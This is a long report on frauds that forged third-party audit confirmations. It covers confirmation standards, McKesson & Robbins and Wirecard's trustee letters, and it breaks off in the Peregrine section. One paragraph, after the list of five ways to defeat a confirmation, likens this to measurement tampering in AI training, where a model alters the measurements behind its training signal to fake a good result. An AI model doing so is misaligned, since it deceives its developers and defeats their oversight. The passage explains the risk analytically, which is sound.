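# Accounting frauds that forged independent third-party confirmations

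## What an audit confirmation is and how one is carried out

An external confirmation is a written answer about a balance or a transaction that an outside party sends directly to a company's auditor. For example, the auditor writes to the company's bank to ask how much the company had on deposit on the last day of its financial year, and the bank's reply is the confirmation. Auditors call the outside party the confirming party. It is usually a bank or a customer, but sometimes a lender or a trustee.

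Auditors use the procedure in nearly every audit, but it has failed to catch some very large frauds. At the Italian food group Parmalat, the Indian software company Satyam, the American futures broker Peregrine and the German payments company Wirecard, auditors held documents that seemed to come from outside the company and matched its books, but the money was not there.

### What the auditor is testing

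A company's managers write its financial statements. An auditor, who is an independent accountant, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or lies large enough to matter to someone relying on the statements. Each figure involves several claims, which auditors call assertions. A line reading "cash, $50 million" implies that the money exists, that it belongs to the company and no lender has a claim on it, and that the figure includes all of the company's cash. Auditors test these assertions separately because good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

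The US standard on confirmations is *AS 2310* (2023), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under the standard, a confirmation can support, for example, the claims that cash, investments and receivables (money that customers owe) exist, that sales occurred, and that the company has recorded all its debts.

To test whether a recorded asset exists, the auditor starts from its entry in the books and looks for the asset itself. An auditor can inspect a truck or a warehouse full of goods, but a bank deposit is only a debt the bank owes the company, and a receivable is a debt owed by a customer. The debtor is the natural party to ask about a debt, because it has the records and ordinarily doesn't want to overstate what it owes.

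An auditor cannot verify a company's accounts from the company's own records alone. Suppose a manager invents a $40,000 sale, enters it in the ledger, and writes a matching order, invoice and delivery note. The auditor will learn almost nothing from finding that the four records agree, because the manager wrote them all. The customer's answer is stronger evidence because the manager did not write it.

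Many countries follow ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations. Its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505 External Confirmations* (2022), treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it exists as a document. It concludes that, depending on the circumstances, confirmations the auditor receives directly "may" be more reliable than evidence the company generates. The qualification is right because an outside source helps only as long as the company cannot write the answer, alter it or pay for it.

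### McKesson and Robbins

American auditors knew about confirmation long before they had to use it. A 1912 textbook by Robert Montgomery stressed its importance for bank deposits and receivables. Confirmation became compulsory because of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that Philip Musica, a twice-convicted felon, ran under the name F. Donald Coster.

Musica's three brothers worked with him, also under false names, two inside the company and one outside. Together they invented a trade in crude drugs, the raw materials of medicines. On paper, the company sold these drugs abroad through a sales agency, W. W. Smith & Co., a shell the brothers controlled. Henselmann and Hofmann, in *Case 1*, put the fictitious inventories and receivables at more than 20% of the company's stated assets at the end of 1937, or roughly $20 million out of $87 million.

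Musica always kept the imaginary department's sales and inventory records in order for the auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, discovered that the agency was bogus, and the scandal became public in December 1938. According to Time's *ACCOUNTING*, one of the auditing firm's men then protested that this was "the best-run department in the business."

The auditors had carried out other checks but had not asked the customers. The profession's national body responded within months. In May 1939 its council adopted a report that recommended extra procedures on inventories and receivables as generally accepted practice (American Institute of Accountants, 1941). The resulting rule required auditors to confirm receivables by writing directly to customers, unless they had particular grounds not to. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who skipped this step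 also had to disclose that in the audit report (PCAOB, 2023).

It is less clear that the new rule would have caught Musica. A letter to W. W. Smith & Co. would have reached someone involved in the scheme, who would presumably have confirmed whatever the books showed. Letters to the supposed foreign buyers might have exposed the fraud, but only if the auditors had found the buyers' addresses themselves.

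### Deciding what to ask

The current AS 2310 applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It replaced a standard that the accounting profession adopted in 1991. The PCAOB took over that standard in 2003 and changed it little, despite attempts to rewrite it in 2009 and 2010. By 2023 auditors were sending many requests electronically, often through commercial intermediaries. PCAOB inspectors also kept finding faults in how auditors used confirmations, and the PCAOB cites enforcement cases in which auditors had lost control of the process.

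The largest change is that auditors must now confirm cash that third parties hold for the company, or read the third party's records directly. The old standard contained a presumption that auditors would confirm receivables, a legacy of McKesson & Robbins, but it had no such requirement for cash, though many of the larger firms recommended or required confirming cash under their own policies.

The auditor, not the company, begins by choosing which accounts and balances to confirm. For cash, this requires understanding how the company's treasury works and the substance of its arrangements with outside parties. The auditor should also consider asking banks about credit lines, other debts and guarantees. Where a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk, the auditor should consider confirming its terms as well as its amount, because the customer may have a side agreement, such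 as an undisclosed promise that it can return the goods and pay nothing.

In a positive request, the auditor asks the confirming party to reply in every case. Usually the letter gives the figure from the company's books, and the confirming party agrees or disagrees. This is easy to answer, but a busy clerk can sign without looking anything up. To avoid that problem, the auditor can send a blank-form request, which leaves out the amount so that the confirming party must supply it from its own records. Blank forms have a lower response rate because they take more effort to complete.

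A blank form guards against careless replies, but only partly against fraud. An honest bank has to consult its records to fill in the form. If the company intercepts the letter, however, a forger can copy the missing figure from the company's ledger, and the reply will match the ledger exactly.

In a negative request, the auditor asks for a reply only if the confirming party disagrees. Silence counts as agreement, which makes this much the weakest form of request, since the letter may have been lost or thrown away. People also object selectively. IAASA gives the example of bank depositors, who are likely to write in if the letter understates their balance and less likely to if it overstates it. The frauds in this report pose a worse problem, because an invented customer never writes in to disagree. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own, but says they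 may suffice alongside other tests, for instance where the risk is low, the auditor has tested the company's controls, and the balances are small, numerous and similar.

### Choosing the confirming party and finding its address

The auditor should send the request to someone who knows the answer. At a bank, that might be the official who handles the company's account. If the auditor suspects a risk of fraud, one recognised response is to address the request to a particular person there.

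A confirming party who knows the facts may still have reasons to lie. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who is aware of information about a potential confirming party's motives, willingness to respond or freedom from bias should consider it, along with its source. If no suitable party exists, the auditor uses other procedures. The duty to consider such information covers only what the auditor is aware of, and a company that secretly controls a confirming party will try to keep the auditor from finding out.

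Under AS 2310, the auditor must then determine that the requests are properly addressed, using whatever method seems suitable. IAASA says this includes testing the validity of some or all of the addresses before the letters go out, and checking again before any follow-up. The easiest place to get a customer's address is the company's own customer file, but an auditor who uses that address without checking it against another source lets the company control where the request is sent.

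### Sending the request and receiving the answer

The auditor sends the request directly to the confirming party and receives the reply directly from it, so that nobody at the company being audited can stop or change either letter.

The company still plays some part, because banks and customers may be unwilling to discuss its affairs without its permission. Requests therefore commonly carry an authorisation from management, so the company often knows who is about to receive a letter. Management can also refuse to let the auditor write to somebody, typically citing a lawsuit or negotiation. Under ISA 505 the auditor must then ask for the reasons, look for evidence that they are genuine, reconsider the risk of fraud and get the evidence it wanted from the letter some other way. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor reports it to the company's board, or whoever else oversees management,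 and it may affect the audit opinion.

Many confirmations now travel through an electronic intermediary, a firm whose platform carries requests and answers between auditors and confirming parties. The auditor may use one after a test in three parts. The auditor has to

- understand the controls by which the intermediary prevents anyone from intercepting or altering messages;
- determine that those controls are well designed and actually working, and update this work if it dates from earlier in the year;
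- assess whether the company could override the controls, for instance because it owns part of the intermediary or has some other business tie or contractual right over it.

The auditor should not use an intermediary if the company can override the intermediary's controls. If those controls are weak, the auditor may use the intermediary only after addressing the risk through other audit work, and asking the intermediary for reassurance is not enough.

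With direct access, the auditor looks up the figure in the bank's own system, for example on its secure website, instead of exchanging letters with the bank, so there is no reply to forge. A bank statement that the company prints and hands over is a different kind of evidence, because it passes through the company before reaching the auditor.

### Judging what comes back

Before using a response as evidence, the auditor has to evaluate whether it is reliable. The PCAOB gives three examples of signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a response: it comes from a postal or email address other than the one on the request, it has no signature or other identification of the sender, or it includes nothing, such as a copy of the request or the earlier emails, to show that the sender is replying to the auditor's request.

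These checks can catch a clumsy forgery, but a forger who has the original request can pass all of them, because the request contains the address, the name and the text to attach. Under ISA 505, the auditor can also contact the confirming party through another channel, for instance by telephoning to ask whether it sent the email. This works only if the telephone number is genuine, so the auditor faces the same problem as with the address. ISA 505 also lists both fewer and more replies than the auditor expected as possible signs of fraud. A high number of replies can be suspicious because many real customers are busy and ignore the letter, while a forger answers every one.

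A confirmation exception is a difference between what the confirming party says and what the company told the auditor. Many exceptions have innocent explanations. For example, if a customer records a payment on December 30 and the company receives it on January 3, their records differ for those few days, though neither is wrong. The auditor determines whether each exception, alone or together with others, indicates a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls, or both, generally by checking information from outside the company.

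If a letter gets no answer, the auditor writes again. If the confirming party mistakenly sends its answer to the company, the auditor asks it to send the answer again, directly to the auditor, and treats the item as a nonresponse if nothing arrives. An answer given only by telephone also counts as a nonresponse. For each nonresponse, and for each answer the auditor cannot establish as reliable, the auditor performs what the standard calls alternative procedures. For cash, that can mean viewing the account on the bank's website. For a receivable, it can mean checking whether the customer paid in the following weeks and whether the payments match the invoices, or examining shipping documents, purchase orders and signed contracts. The auditor also has to consider what a missing or unreliable answer implies about the risk of fraud.

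Most of the alternatives to confirming receivables provide weaker evidence, because the auditor is comparing documents, such as the purchase order and the contract, that all come from the company. The PCAOB lets auditors skip confirming receivables if they have learned from experience not to expect answers, but they must document the decision and gather outside information indirectly, from documents that the company received from others. If the receivables carry a significant risk, they must also tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. ISA 505 is stricter when the auditor has concluded that an answer is necessary, perhaps because the only good information lies outside the company or the danger of collusion inside it is too great to rely on anything it provides. Alternative procedures are then not enough, and an auditor who gets no answer must consider changing the audit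 opinion.

### ISA 505 and the American rules for private companies

Auditors of US companies outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, mostly private ones, follow standards set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). AICPA's *Exposure Draft, Proposed SAS External Confirmations* (2025) proposed a revised confirmation standard in February 2025. The institute's standards board approved the final version, SAS No. 150, on May 14, 2026, and the text came out in July. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations* reports that it applies to periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, with early adoption possible. The standard brings the private-company rules closer to AS 2310 by requiring auditors to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist, allowing direct access to satisfy that requirement, and setting new conditions for negative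 requests.

ISA 505 is further behind, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is still revising it. The current version requires auditors to consider confirmation but not to confirm any particular balance, and it lets them rely on negative requests alone if four conditions are all met. According to an agenda paper from Australia's standard-setter, AUASB (2026), the project team favoured two changes in March 2026. Auditors would have to consider confirming balances such as cash and receivables where the risk is high, though they would not have to confirm them, and they could use negative requests only alongside other tests. The team worried that a fixed duty to confirm would encourage box-ticking and conflict with data protection laws across borders. The Australian board may not have been persuaded, as its June minutes record a question about whether confirming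 cash should be compulsory. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the IAASB plans to review a consultation draft in December 2026 and, if it approves the draft, open the consultation in February 2027. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the first quarter of 2028 for the final standard.

### Five ways to defeat a confirmation

In relying on a confirmation, the auditor assumes that the confirming party is independent, that the address belongs to that party, that nobody tampers with the letters in transit, that the person who replies is honest, and that the request covers what matters. A company can make any of these assumptions false.

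1. **It chooses a confirming party that it controls.** The auditor writes to a real person at a real address and gets a real signature. Every check on the transmission succeeds, because nobody has interfered with it. Only knowledge of the relationship would help, as with the trustee in the Wirecard case.

2. **It supplies a false address.** The auditor posts the letter personally, and it goes to an accomplice or to a mailbox that the company rents. The answer then comes back from exactly the address on the request, so the warning sign about mismatched addresses never appears.

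3. **It intercepts the request or forges the answer.** The confirming party is genuine and independent but never takes part. Parmalat's forged bank letter is the best-known example.

4. **It corrupts someone at the genuine source.** A bank employee or a customer's manager signs a false statement, for money or as a favour. The address is right, the letterhead is right, and an auditor who telephones to check may well reach the same person.

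5. **It obtains a true answer to a misleading question.** The bank correctly reports the balance on December 31, and the auditor has not asked whether the company borrowed the money on December 30 or pledged it to secure somebody else's loan. A customer correctly confirms an invoice without mentioning the side agreement that lets it send everything back.

These methods differ in how many outsiders have to lie. Forging an answer requires none, and using a false address may also require none if the company's own staff collect the mail. Corrupting a source takes at least one willing person at a real institution, who can later confess or ask for more money. If the question is misleading, the confirming party can answer honestly. The stricter rules on cash work best against forged answers and false addresses, particularly where the auditor reads the bank's records directly. They do little to detect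 a bank balance that is real on the date being confirmed but withdrawn the next day.

The same question arises in training an AI model. Developers train a model to increase a training signal, which is a score or other feedback on its work, and they may base that signal on several measurements so that one can check another. If the model can influence all of them, they may agree because of measurement tampering, in which the model changes the measurements to show a good result that did not happen.

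## Choosing whom to ask: Wirecard and its trustee

Wirecard's auditors wrote to a real firm at its real address, and the firm sent back false answers. Wirecard was a payments company based outside Munich and a member of the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. For several years its auditors accepted a Singapore trustee's word that it held large sums for Wirecard, without hearing from the bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency.

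### The business in Asia

When somebody pays an online shop by card, a payment service provider passes the card data to the banks. An acquirer, usually a bank, then collects the money from the card network and pays the shop, less a fee. If the shop doesn't deliver the goods and can't refund the customer, the acquirer must give the refund, so it holds back part of the shop's money for a while as security.

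Wirecard did this work through its own bank. It also claimed to run a second business, third-party acquiring, in which it referred merchants to outside companies that processed their payments and owed Wirecard a commission. The main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore. According to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*, three partners contributed most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018.

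EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited the Wirecard group and recorded in its working papers why Wirecard, a payments company, would hand its customers to others. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), the report of four auditors who spent a month with EY's files for a parliamentary inquiry, gives the explanation. The customers were merchants that ran pornography, dating and gambling sites, online pharmacies and multi-level marketing schemes, and Wirecard's bank had no licence in some of the places where they were based. Visa also supposedly supervised such merchants less strictly in Asia, and Wirecard risked losing its own Visa licence if it handled too many of them itself.

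This story is plausible, and it left an auditor with very few people to ask. The merchants signed contracts only with the partner, which Wirecard preferred for the sake of its reputation. An ordinary acquirer's auditor could write to a sample of shops, but Wirecard's auditor had to get even the shops' names from the partners or from Wirecard. Rödl & Partner found no contracts in EY's files between the partners and their merchants, or between the partners and their banks. EY supported its view of Wirecard's role with notes of interviews with the partners and a description of the business signed by two Wirecard executives.

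### How commissions became cash in escrow

Every sale a company records must produce either cash or a receivable, which is a claim on whoever owes the money. In EY's illustration of Wirecard's method, the merchants' fees came to 5, and the partner kept 2 for its costs and owed Wirecard the remaining 3. Wirecard recorded revenue of 5, costs of 2 and a receivable of 3. The partner eventually pays the 3 if the merchants are real, but if they are invented it never does, and the unpaid amount grows with each year's sales until an auditor asks about it.

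The contracts contained a reason. A partner had to pay Wirecard's commission after six to nine months. But Wirecard had agreed to cover most of the losses that a partner might suffer on these merchants, and to leave security with the partner for that purpose. Part of the security was a cash deposit, which in Al Alam's case began at €10 million and later rose to €20 million. On top of that came a reserve equal to 33% of the past twelve months' prepaid sales, such as subscriptions, where customers might demand refunds long after paying. When commission fell due, Wirecard and the partner relabelled it as part of the reserve, and no money moved. The partner had to pay out only when

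unpaid commission + reserve > security required.

Rödl & Partner pointed out that because the required security grew with sales, a partner whose business was expanding quickly could keep nearly everything. Anyone who agreed to these terms had already accepted that a very profitable business would produce very little cash.

The terms were odd because an acquirer normally takes its security from the merchant, but here Wirecard, which had made the introduction, was also putting up large sums. EY did not examine whether this was usual in the market. It noted that no partner had defaulted from 2011 to 2013 and that management had identified no liability risks for Wirecard, and it repeated this sentence unchanged in its working papers for every year from 2015 to 2018. Wirecard was leaving more and more money as security against losses that it said it saw no sign of.

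An EY memorandum of March 3, 2016 noted that the partners had no contractual duty to keep the money in restricted accounts or with a trustee. To check that a partner had not spent it, Wirecard's managers asked the partner's managers in meetings that they did not formally document.

An escrow account, in which a trustee holds money for others until agreed conditions are met, seemed to remove this worry. Wirecard claimed that from 2015 Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore firm, held the proceeds of Wirecard's Asian business in such accounts at OCBC, a local bank. Wirecard could now report cash in a bank instead of a debt owed by a little-known company in Dubai. The change also gave auditors a new, more respectable-looking party to ask for confirmation.

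The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times investigation, reports that the claimed balance grew from about €150 million at the end of 2015 to €1.9 billion by June 2020. Prosecutors in Munich allege that the underlying sales were invented. If so, that would explain the growth, because Wirecard had to add each year's fictitious commission to the balance and could never spend it.

### Two confirmations for one Irish company

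Much of this business ran through Wirecard UK and Ireland, a subsidiary in Dublin. In 2016 it reported revenue of €200.2 million, about 93% of it through Al Alam. A small Irish firm, Byrne Curtin Kelly, audited the 2016 and 2017 accounts and gave both a clean opinion. IAASA, which regulates auditors in Ireland, later investigated, and its *In the Matter of Tony Kelly* describes the evidence available to the firm's audit partner.

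In a letter on his findings for 2017, Kelly observed that about €94 million of turnover had gone through Al Alam that year, but the company had received only €14 million. Over the same period, €150 million had supposedly moved from Al Alam to the escrow account, whose balance rose from €177,533,035 to €327,533,035. No agreement specified when the company could get its money back. Kelly warned that the whole €327 million might be lost if the trustee failed, and he recommended a release agreement and monthly statements.

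The figures are stranger than his letter suggests. Al Alam had apparently paid out €164 million in a year when it handled €94 million of turnover. It may also have been settling old debts, but the difference needed an explanation. The balance had also grown by exactly €150,000,000, although an account of that size would ordinarily earn interest or incur charges over twelve months. This doesn't prove a forgery, since the bank might have settled interest and fees elsewhere, but one genuine bank statement would have cleared it up.

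Kelly's firm asked Citadelle for a confirmation on January 26, 2018 and received one on March 22. It gave the balance as €327,533,035, while the Irish company's ledger showed €293,265,817. The confirmation exception was €34,267,218, with the trustee claiming to hold more than the company had recorded. A forger working from the ledger would have matched its figure, so the mismatch suggests, but doesn't prove, that whoever wrote the letter was using something other than the company's books.

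IAASA found no evidence that Kelly had obtained bank statements, or a reconciliation of the two figures from management. There was some evidence that management had never reconciled the account, which held most of the company's cash, and had no access to its statements. IAASA concluded that Kelly should have challenged this. He had also tested fifteen sales for 2017, covering 1.1% of the total, none of which had gone through Al Alam. Kelly admitted the contraventions and accepted a severe reprimand and a fine of €19,500.

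At the end of 2018 the Irish company reported €311.85 million in cash, of which €305.5 million, or 98%, was in escrow. IAASA made the same criticism of how the auditors had confirmed the escrow balance in its notices on Kelly and on another accountant, Gray. According to The Irish Times' *Former auditors of Wirecard's Irish unit fined and reprimanded* (2023), the auditors had obtained confirmations only from Citadelle and Al Alam, not from the bank.

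The auditors had heard from both Al Alam, which had supposedly paid the money in, and Citadelle, which had supposedly received it. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if the two firms had been independent of each other and of Wirecard.

The two confirming parties, Citadelle and Al Alam, apparently were not independent of each other. Oliver Bellenhaus, a senior Wirecard executive in Dubai, has told the court in Munich that in later years he made bank statements and balance confirmations on Citadelle's behalf. By his account, Citadelle forwarded them to EY. He reportedly had a role at Al Alam as well. If that is right, both parties were under common control, and their agreement showed only that his figures were consistent. A later section calculates how little such agreement is worth as evidence.

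Another weakness, which did not depend on Bellenhaus, was that neither Citadelle nor Al Alam was the bank. Both were describing an account on the bank's ledger, which the auditors never saw. Even if both firms had been honest, they could have been wrong about the account, for instance if the same person had shown them the same forged statement.

Even without Bellenhaus's later court testimony, an auditor in 2018 could have asked what sort of firm Citadelle was. The Singapore police describe it as a local accounting and auditing company that also provided corporate secretarial services, the routine paperwork of keeping a company registered. Such a firm may hold money for clients, but €300 million for a single Irish subsidiary was a reason to ask the bank directly. Under auditing rules, the auditor should send a request to somebody who knows the answer and consider any sign of bias. Citadelle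 would certainly have known whether it held the money, but the auditor also had to consider its reasons for saying that it did.

### March 2016: the trustee tells the truth

The group's auditor had received a much larger exception two years before the Irish one. The Irish Times reconstructs the episode from documents that the Financial Times reviewed and evidence at the Munich trial.

EY was auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2015, the first year of the escrow arrangement. In February and March 2016 it wrote to Citadelle, asking it to confirm the group's total balances and break them down by company. Wirecard's books showed about €150 million at Citadelle, but in late March Citadelle's director replied in writing that, as of December 31, 2015, it was holding "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in its accounts.

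On March 29 EY emailed Wirecard and asked it to "clarify the matter". According to Bellenhaus, Citadelle's answer "caused a lot of action" inside the company, because it threatened to expose the fraud. Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, replied to EY that Citadelle had been referring to "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that EY would "surely" receive another confirmation, because Citadelle always had two departments working on such things. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

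That same day Citadelle sent Wirecard a second email, this time confirming that it did hold the €150 million in escrow. It later gave EY the same assurance, according to people familiar with the details. EY continued to audit Wirecard as the claimed balance grew.

The procedure had worked up to the last week of March, and the failure came afterwards, in how the exception was handled. EY had picked a confirming party, written to it and asked it to provide figures, much as in a blank-form request. Because of what the newspaper calls a lack of co-ordination between Singapore, Dubai and Munich, nobody had told Citadelle what to answer, so EY received a truthful reply.

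Auditors normally ask a client about an exception, since the client is often the only one who can find an innocent explanation. Von Erffa's explanation was not absurd on its face. Citadelle had written of "our accounts", and a trustee might well distinguish between its own accounts and those it administers for somebody else.

But this exception covered the entire balance, and no payment in transit could account for it. By sending the question to Wirecard, EY told the company exactly which answer was a problem and gave it the chance to get that answer changed. Wirecard predicted a correction, and one arrived within hours. EY could expect such a letter if the money existed, but also, perhaps even sooner, if the money did not exist and Wirecard could influence the trustee. The correction was therefore almost no help in determining whether the money existed, and the original denial, which no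 one had any obvious reason to invent, remained unexplained.

An auditor in this position can still ask the company what it thinks, but should not let the company's reply, or anything that results from it, settle the question. EY could have telephoned Citadelle before contacting Wirecard, asked what its letter meant, and requested the account number and a statement. Above all, it could have asked Citadelle to authorise OCBC to answer directly. If von Erffa was right about "trustee cash", this would have needed only a signature from Citadelle.

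In the Irish exception of 2018, by contrast, the auditor seems not to have pursued the difference at all. Both discrepancies appeared because the people producing the false figures had failed to coordinate. Such failures are rare when the fraudsters control most of the answers, so an unexplained exception is more useful to an auditor than a long run of matching letters.

### KPMG asks for the bank records

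The Financial Times learned more by asking different people. It obtained the names of 34 supposed customers of the third-party business and contacted them. In October 2019 it reported that Wirecard's partner had processed billions of euros of payments in the names of clients that no longer existed or that denied ever having dealt with Wirecard. In effect, it had carried out its own confirmation of receivables, with people on whose behalf neither Citadelle nor Al Alam could reply.

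Wirecard's supervisory board responded by hiring another large accounting firm, KPMG, for a special investigation that began on October 31, 2019. At about this time, a new trustee in Manila replaced Citadelle and was supposedly keeping the money at two large Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands. The new accounts had no history, so a confirmation from Manila could at best show that the money was there at the time, not that it had ever been in Singapore.

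KPMG asked for the records underlying the confirmations but still did not have them six months later. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) lists the records that nobody had made available for 2016 to 2018: the transaction data, the contracts between the partners and their merchants, and the account statements and bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. Wirecard had no databases of its own for at least 2016 and 2017, so KPMG needed the partners' cooperation. It had not received this, although two partners had recently said they were willing to cooperate. The New Zealand Herald reported that, for transaction volumes, KPMG had only screenshots from the partners' systems and minutes of quarterly meetings.

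In 2018 Wirecard did receive €50 million, supposedly from one of the Asian escrow accounts. A trustee was said to have wired the money on von Erffa's instructions, and KPMG asked to see his payment authorisation. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), police found evidence that in early 2020 von Erffa forged documents relating to this payment, and Wirecard shared them with KPMG and EY. The newspaper reported that he had admitted the forgery but denied any part in the wider fraud.

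The €50 million matters because moving money is often the best proof that it exists. But the payment showed only that somebody had €50 million to send. It did not show that the sender had another few hundred million, or that the money came from the escrow account rather than another source available to Wirecard's executives. KPMG was right to seek the paperwork, but it was asking Wirecard for it.

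KPMG delivered its report in late April 2020. According to the German wording quoted in Dialog International's *Wirecard AG*, KPMG could confirm neither that the revenue from the partners existed and was correct nor that it did not exist, and called this an obstacle to the investigation. FinTech Futures reported that KPMG was also "unable to conclusively assess" whether the confirmations EY had received were reliable.

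Wirecard presented this as good news. Markus Braun, its chief executive and largest shareholder, told journalists that there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances". On May 3 the company published *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), which describes the revenue as verified to the standard of an ordinary annual audit. Wirecard listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the documents KPMG had received. But these confirmations were in doubt, and KPMG had asked for the bank's records because it wanted evidence that did not come from the partners or trustees.

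By then the confirming parties were shutting down. Al Alam dissolved itself on May 2, according to FinTech Futures' *Al Alam enters liquidation following KPMG’s Wirecard audit*, and four days later Wirecard announced it would liquidate its Dubai subsidiary.

### The banks answer

EY still had to decide whether to sign the 2019 accounts, which depended on €1.9 billion supposedly held in Manila. It reportedly asked Wirecard to transfer part of the money to accounts in Germany as proof, but the money did not arrive. EY also had documents, apparently from the two Philippine banks, confirming the balances. This time the banks themselves responded, telling EY in June 2020 that Wirecard was not their client and the documents were forgeries. Both banks suspected that junior employees had been involved. The Philippine central bank said that none of the missing money had entered the country's financial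 system.

On June 18 Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence of the €1.9 billion. Braun resigned the next day. According to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, the company announced on June 22 that the money was missing. It filed for insolvency on June 25.

Two banks had settled in a few sentences a question that years of letters from a trustee had left open. They looked up a customer and found none, which took no special skill in detecting fraud. OCBC could presumably have run the same check in 2016.

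### EY's defence

EY says it did not ask OCBC directly because of Singapore's bank secrecy laws, and argues that it was legally obliged to rely on the trustee's information instead. It also describes Wirecard as an elaborate fraud in which several parties in different countries set out to deceive the auditor.

A director was willing to sign false letters for two years, and if Bellenhaus's testimony is accurate, EY also received forged bank statements through the trustee. An auditor cannot be expected to detect every conspiracy of that kind.

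The secrecy argument is weaker. Bank secrecy protects the customer, and Singapore's banking law lets a bank disclose information with the customer's written permission. The customer was the trustee, Citadelle, which supposedly held the money for Wirecard. Wirecard could have asked Citadelle to sign a permission, and EY could have insisted on it. A refusal would have been informative, because an honest trustee has little to lose by letting its bank confirm a balance the trustee has already confirmed.

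Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of 2016 to 2018. In spring 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and, more seriously for a firm of EY's size, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

Rödl & Partner had reached a more cautious view in 2021. They credited EY with studying the third-party business intensively, but found that the evidence in the areas they examined was not always highly reliable, because it often consisted of documents written by Wirecard or statements by its executives. They thought that examining the warning signs of fraud systematically could have made EY more critical and led to further checks. Their review was limited to EY's audit files and concentrated on 2014 to 2016. They treated anything undocumented as not done and declined to judge any audit as a whole.

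EY needed an answer from the bank whose own ledger would have recorded the money. The newer American rule on cash held by third parties would not necessarily have made EY ask the bank, because a trustee is also a third party and an auditor could read the rule as requiring a letter to Citadelle.

### What the courts have decided

So far only Singapore's courts have ruled on the confirmation letters. On September 22, 2025, after a 26-day trial, a court convicted Citadelle's director, R. Shanmugaratnam, whom some newspapers call Shan Rajaratnam. The details come from the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). Between March 2016 and April 2018, he issued 13 letters falsely stating that Citadelle held Wirecard funds in escrow, more than €1.1 billion in all. The earliest letters date from the month in which Citadelle contradicted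 itself to EY.

The court found that Shanmugaratnam intended to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries, its auditors, or some combination of them. It found that his motive was to keep his business relationship with two Wirecard executives, Bellenhaus and Jan Marsalek, and with James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman whose Singapore companies were Citadelle's clients. The court convicted O'Sullivan of instigating five of the letters. On January 6, 2026, it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both have indicated that they will appeal their convictions and sentences, so these findings are not yet final.

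Bellenhaus's account of how he produced Citadelle's papers is testimony from a defendant in Munich who has become the prosecution's chief witness, so he has a reason to be useful to the prosecutors. The Singapore judgment supports his main point, that Citadelle's letters were false, but the police summary of the judgment does not mention who typed them.

The Munich trial opened in December 2022 against Braun, Bellenhaus and the former head of accounting. Prosecutors allege that Braun and others booked billions in invented revenue over several years, which Braun denies. *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, his side's written response to the charges, argues that the third-party business was real, that Bellenhaus is not credible, and that Braun believed in the escrow accounts until the company collapsed. Braun claims that a group around Marsalek, who disappeared in 2020, was responsible and diverted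 the profits without Braun's knowledge.

On September 14, 2026, the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the court had found no indication that the business with the partners existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The judges called Braun's theory speculation. They also warned the defendants that they could lose their gains from the fraud if convicted, which in Braun's case come to almost €39 million. These were remarks during the trial, not a verdict, but they leave little doubt about which way the judges are leaning.

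Citadelle was not holding the money it told the auditors it held, whichever side is right in the dispute between Braun and the prosecutors. The prosecutors say the business was invented, which would mean the money never existed, while Braun says it existed and somebody stole it.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reported on December 3 that the court intends to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, after more than three hundred days of hearings. The prosecutors have not yet said what sentences they want. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that Braun has asked for a full day for his closing statement.

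## Finding a genuine address: Peregrine and the false telecom customers

Unlike the auditors' letters at Wirecard, those sent to confirm balances at Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, did not reach the firm they were meant for. US Bank was a good choice of confirming party because it was independent of Peregrine and had no reason to lie about a balance. But the senders had taken the bank's address from Peregrine, so for years their letters went to a post office box that Peregrine's owner controlled.

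### Post Office Box 706

A futures broker holds its customers' money as security for their trades, and US law requires it to keep that money separate from its own. Peregrine reported how much customer money it held to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, and to the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, which also audited the firm. Russell Wasendorf, Peregrine's founder and chief executive, kept some of the money at a bank branch in Cedar Falls, Iowa. The branch belonged to Firstar until a merger in 2001 made it part of US Bank.

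Wasendorf described his method in a signed confession, which Hancox (2012) quotes at length in *Peregrine*. He had run short of capital and had to choose between closing the business and cheating. He ordered that the bank's statements come to him unopened. Within a few hours of receiving one, he made a counterfeit using Photoshop, Excel, scanners and printers, and gave it to the accounting department. His staff then prepared the ledgers, reconciliations and daily reports from the forgery. These records agreed with one another, and most of the staff who prepared them apparently believed they were accurate.

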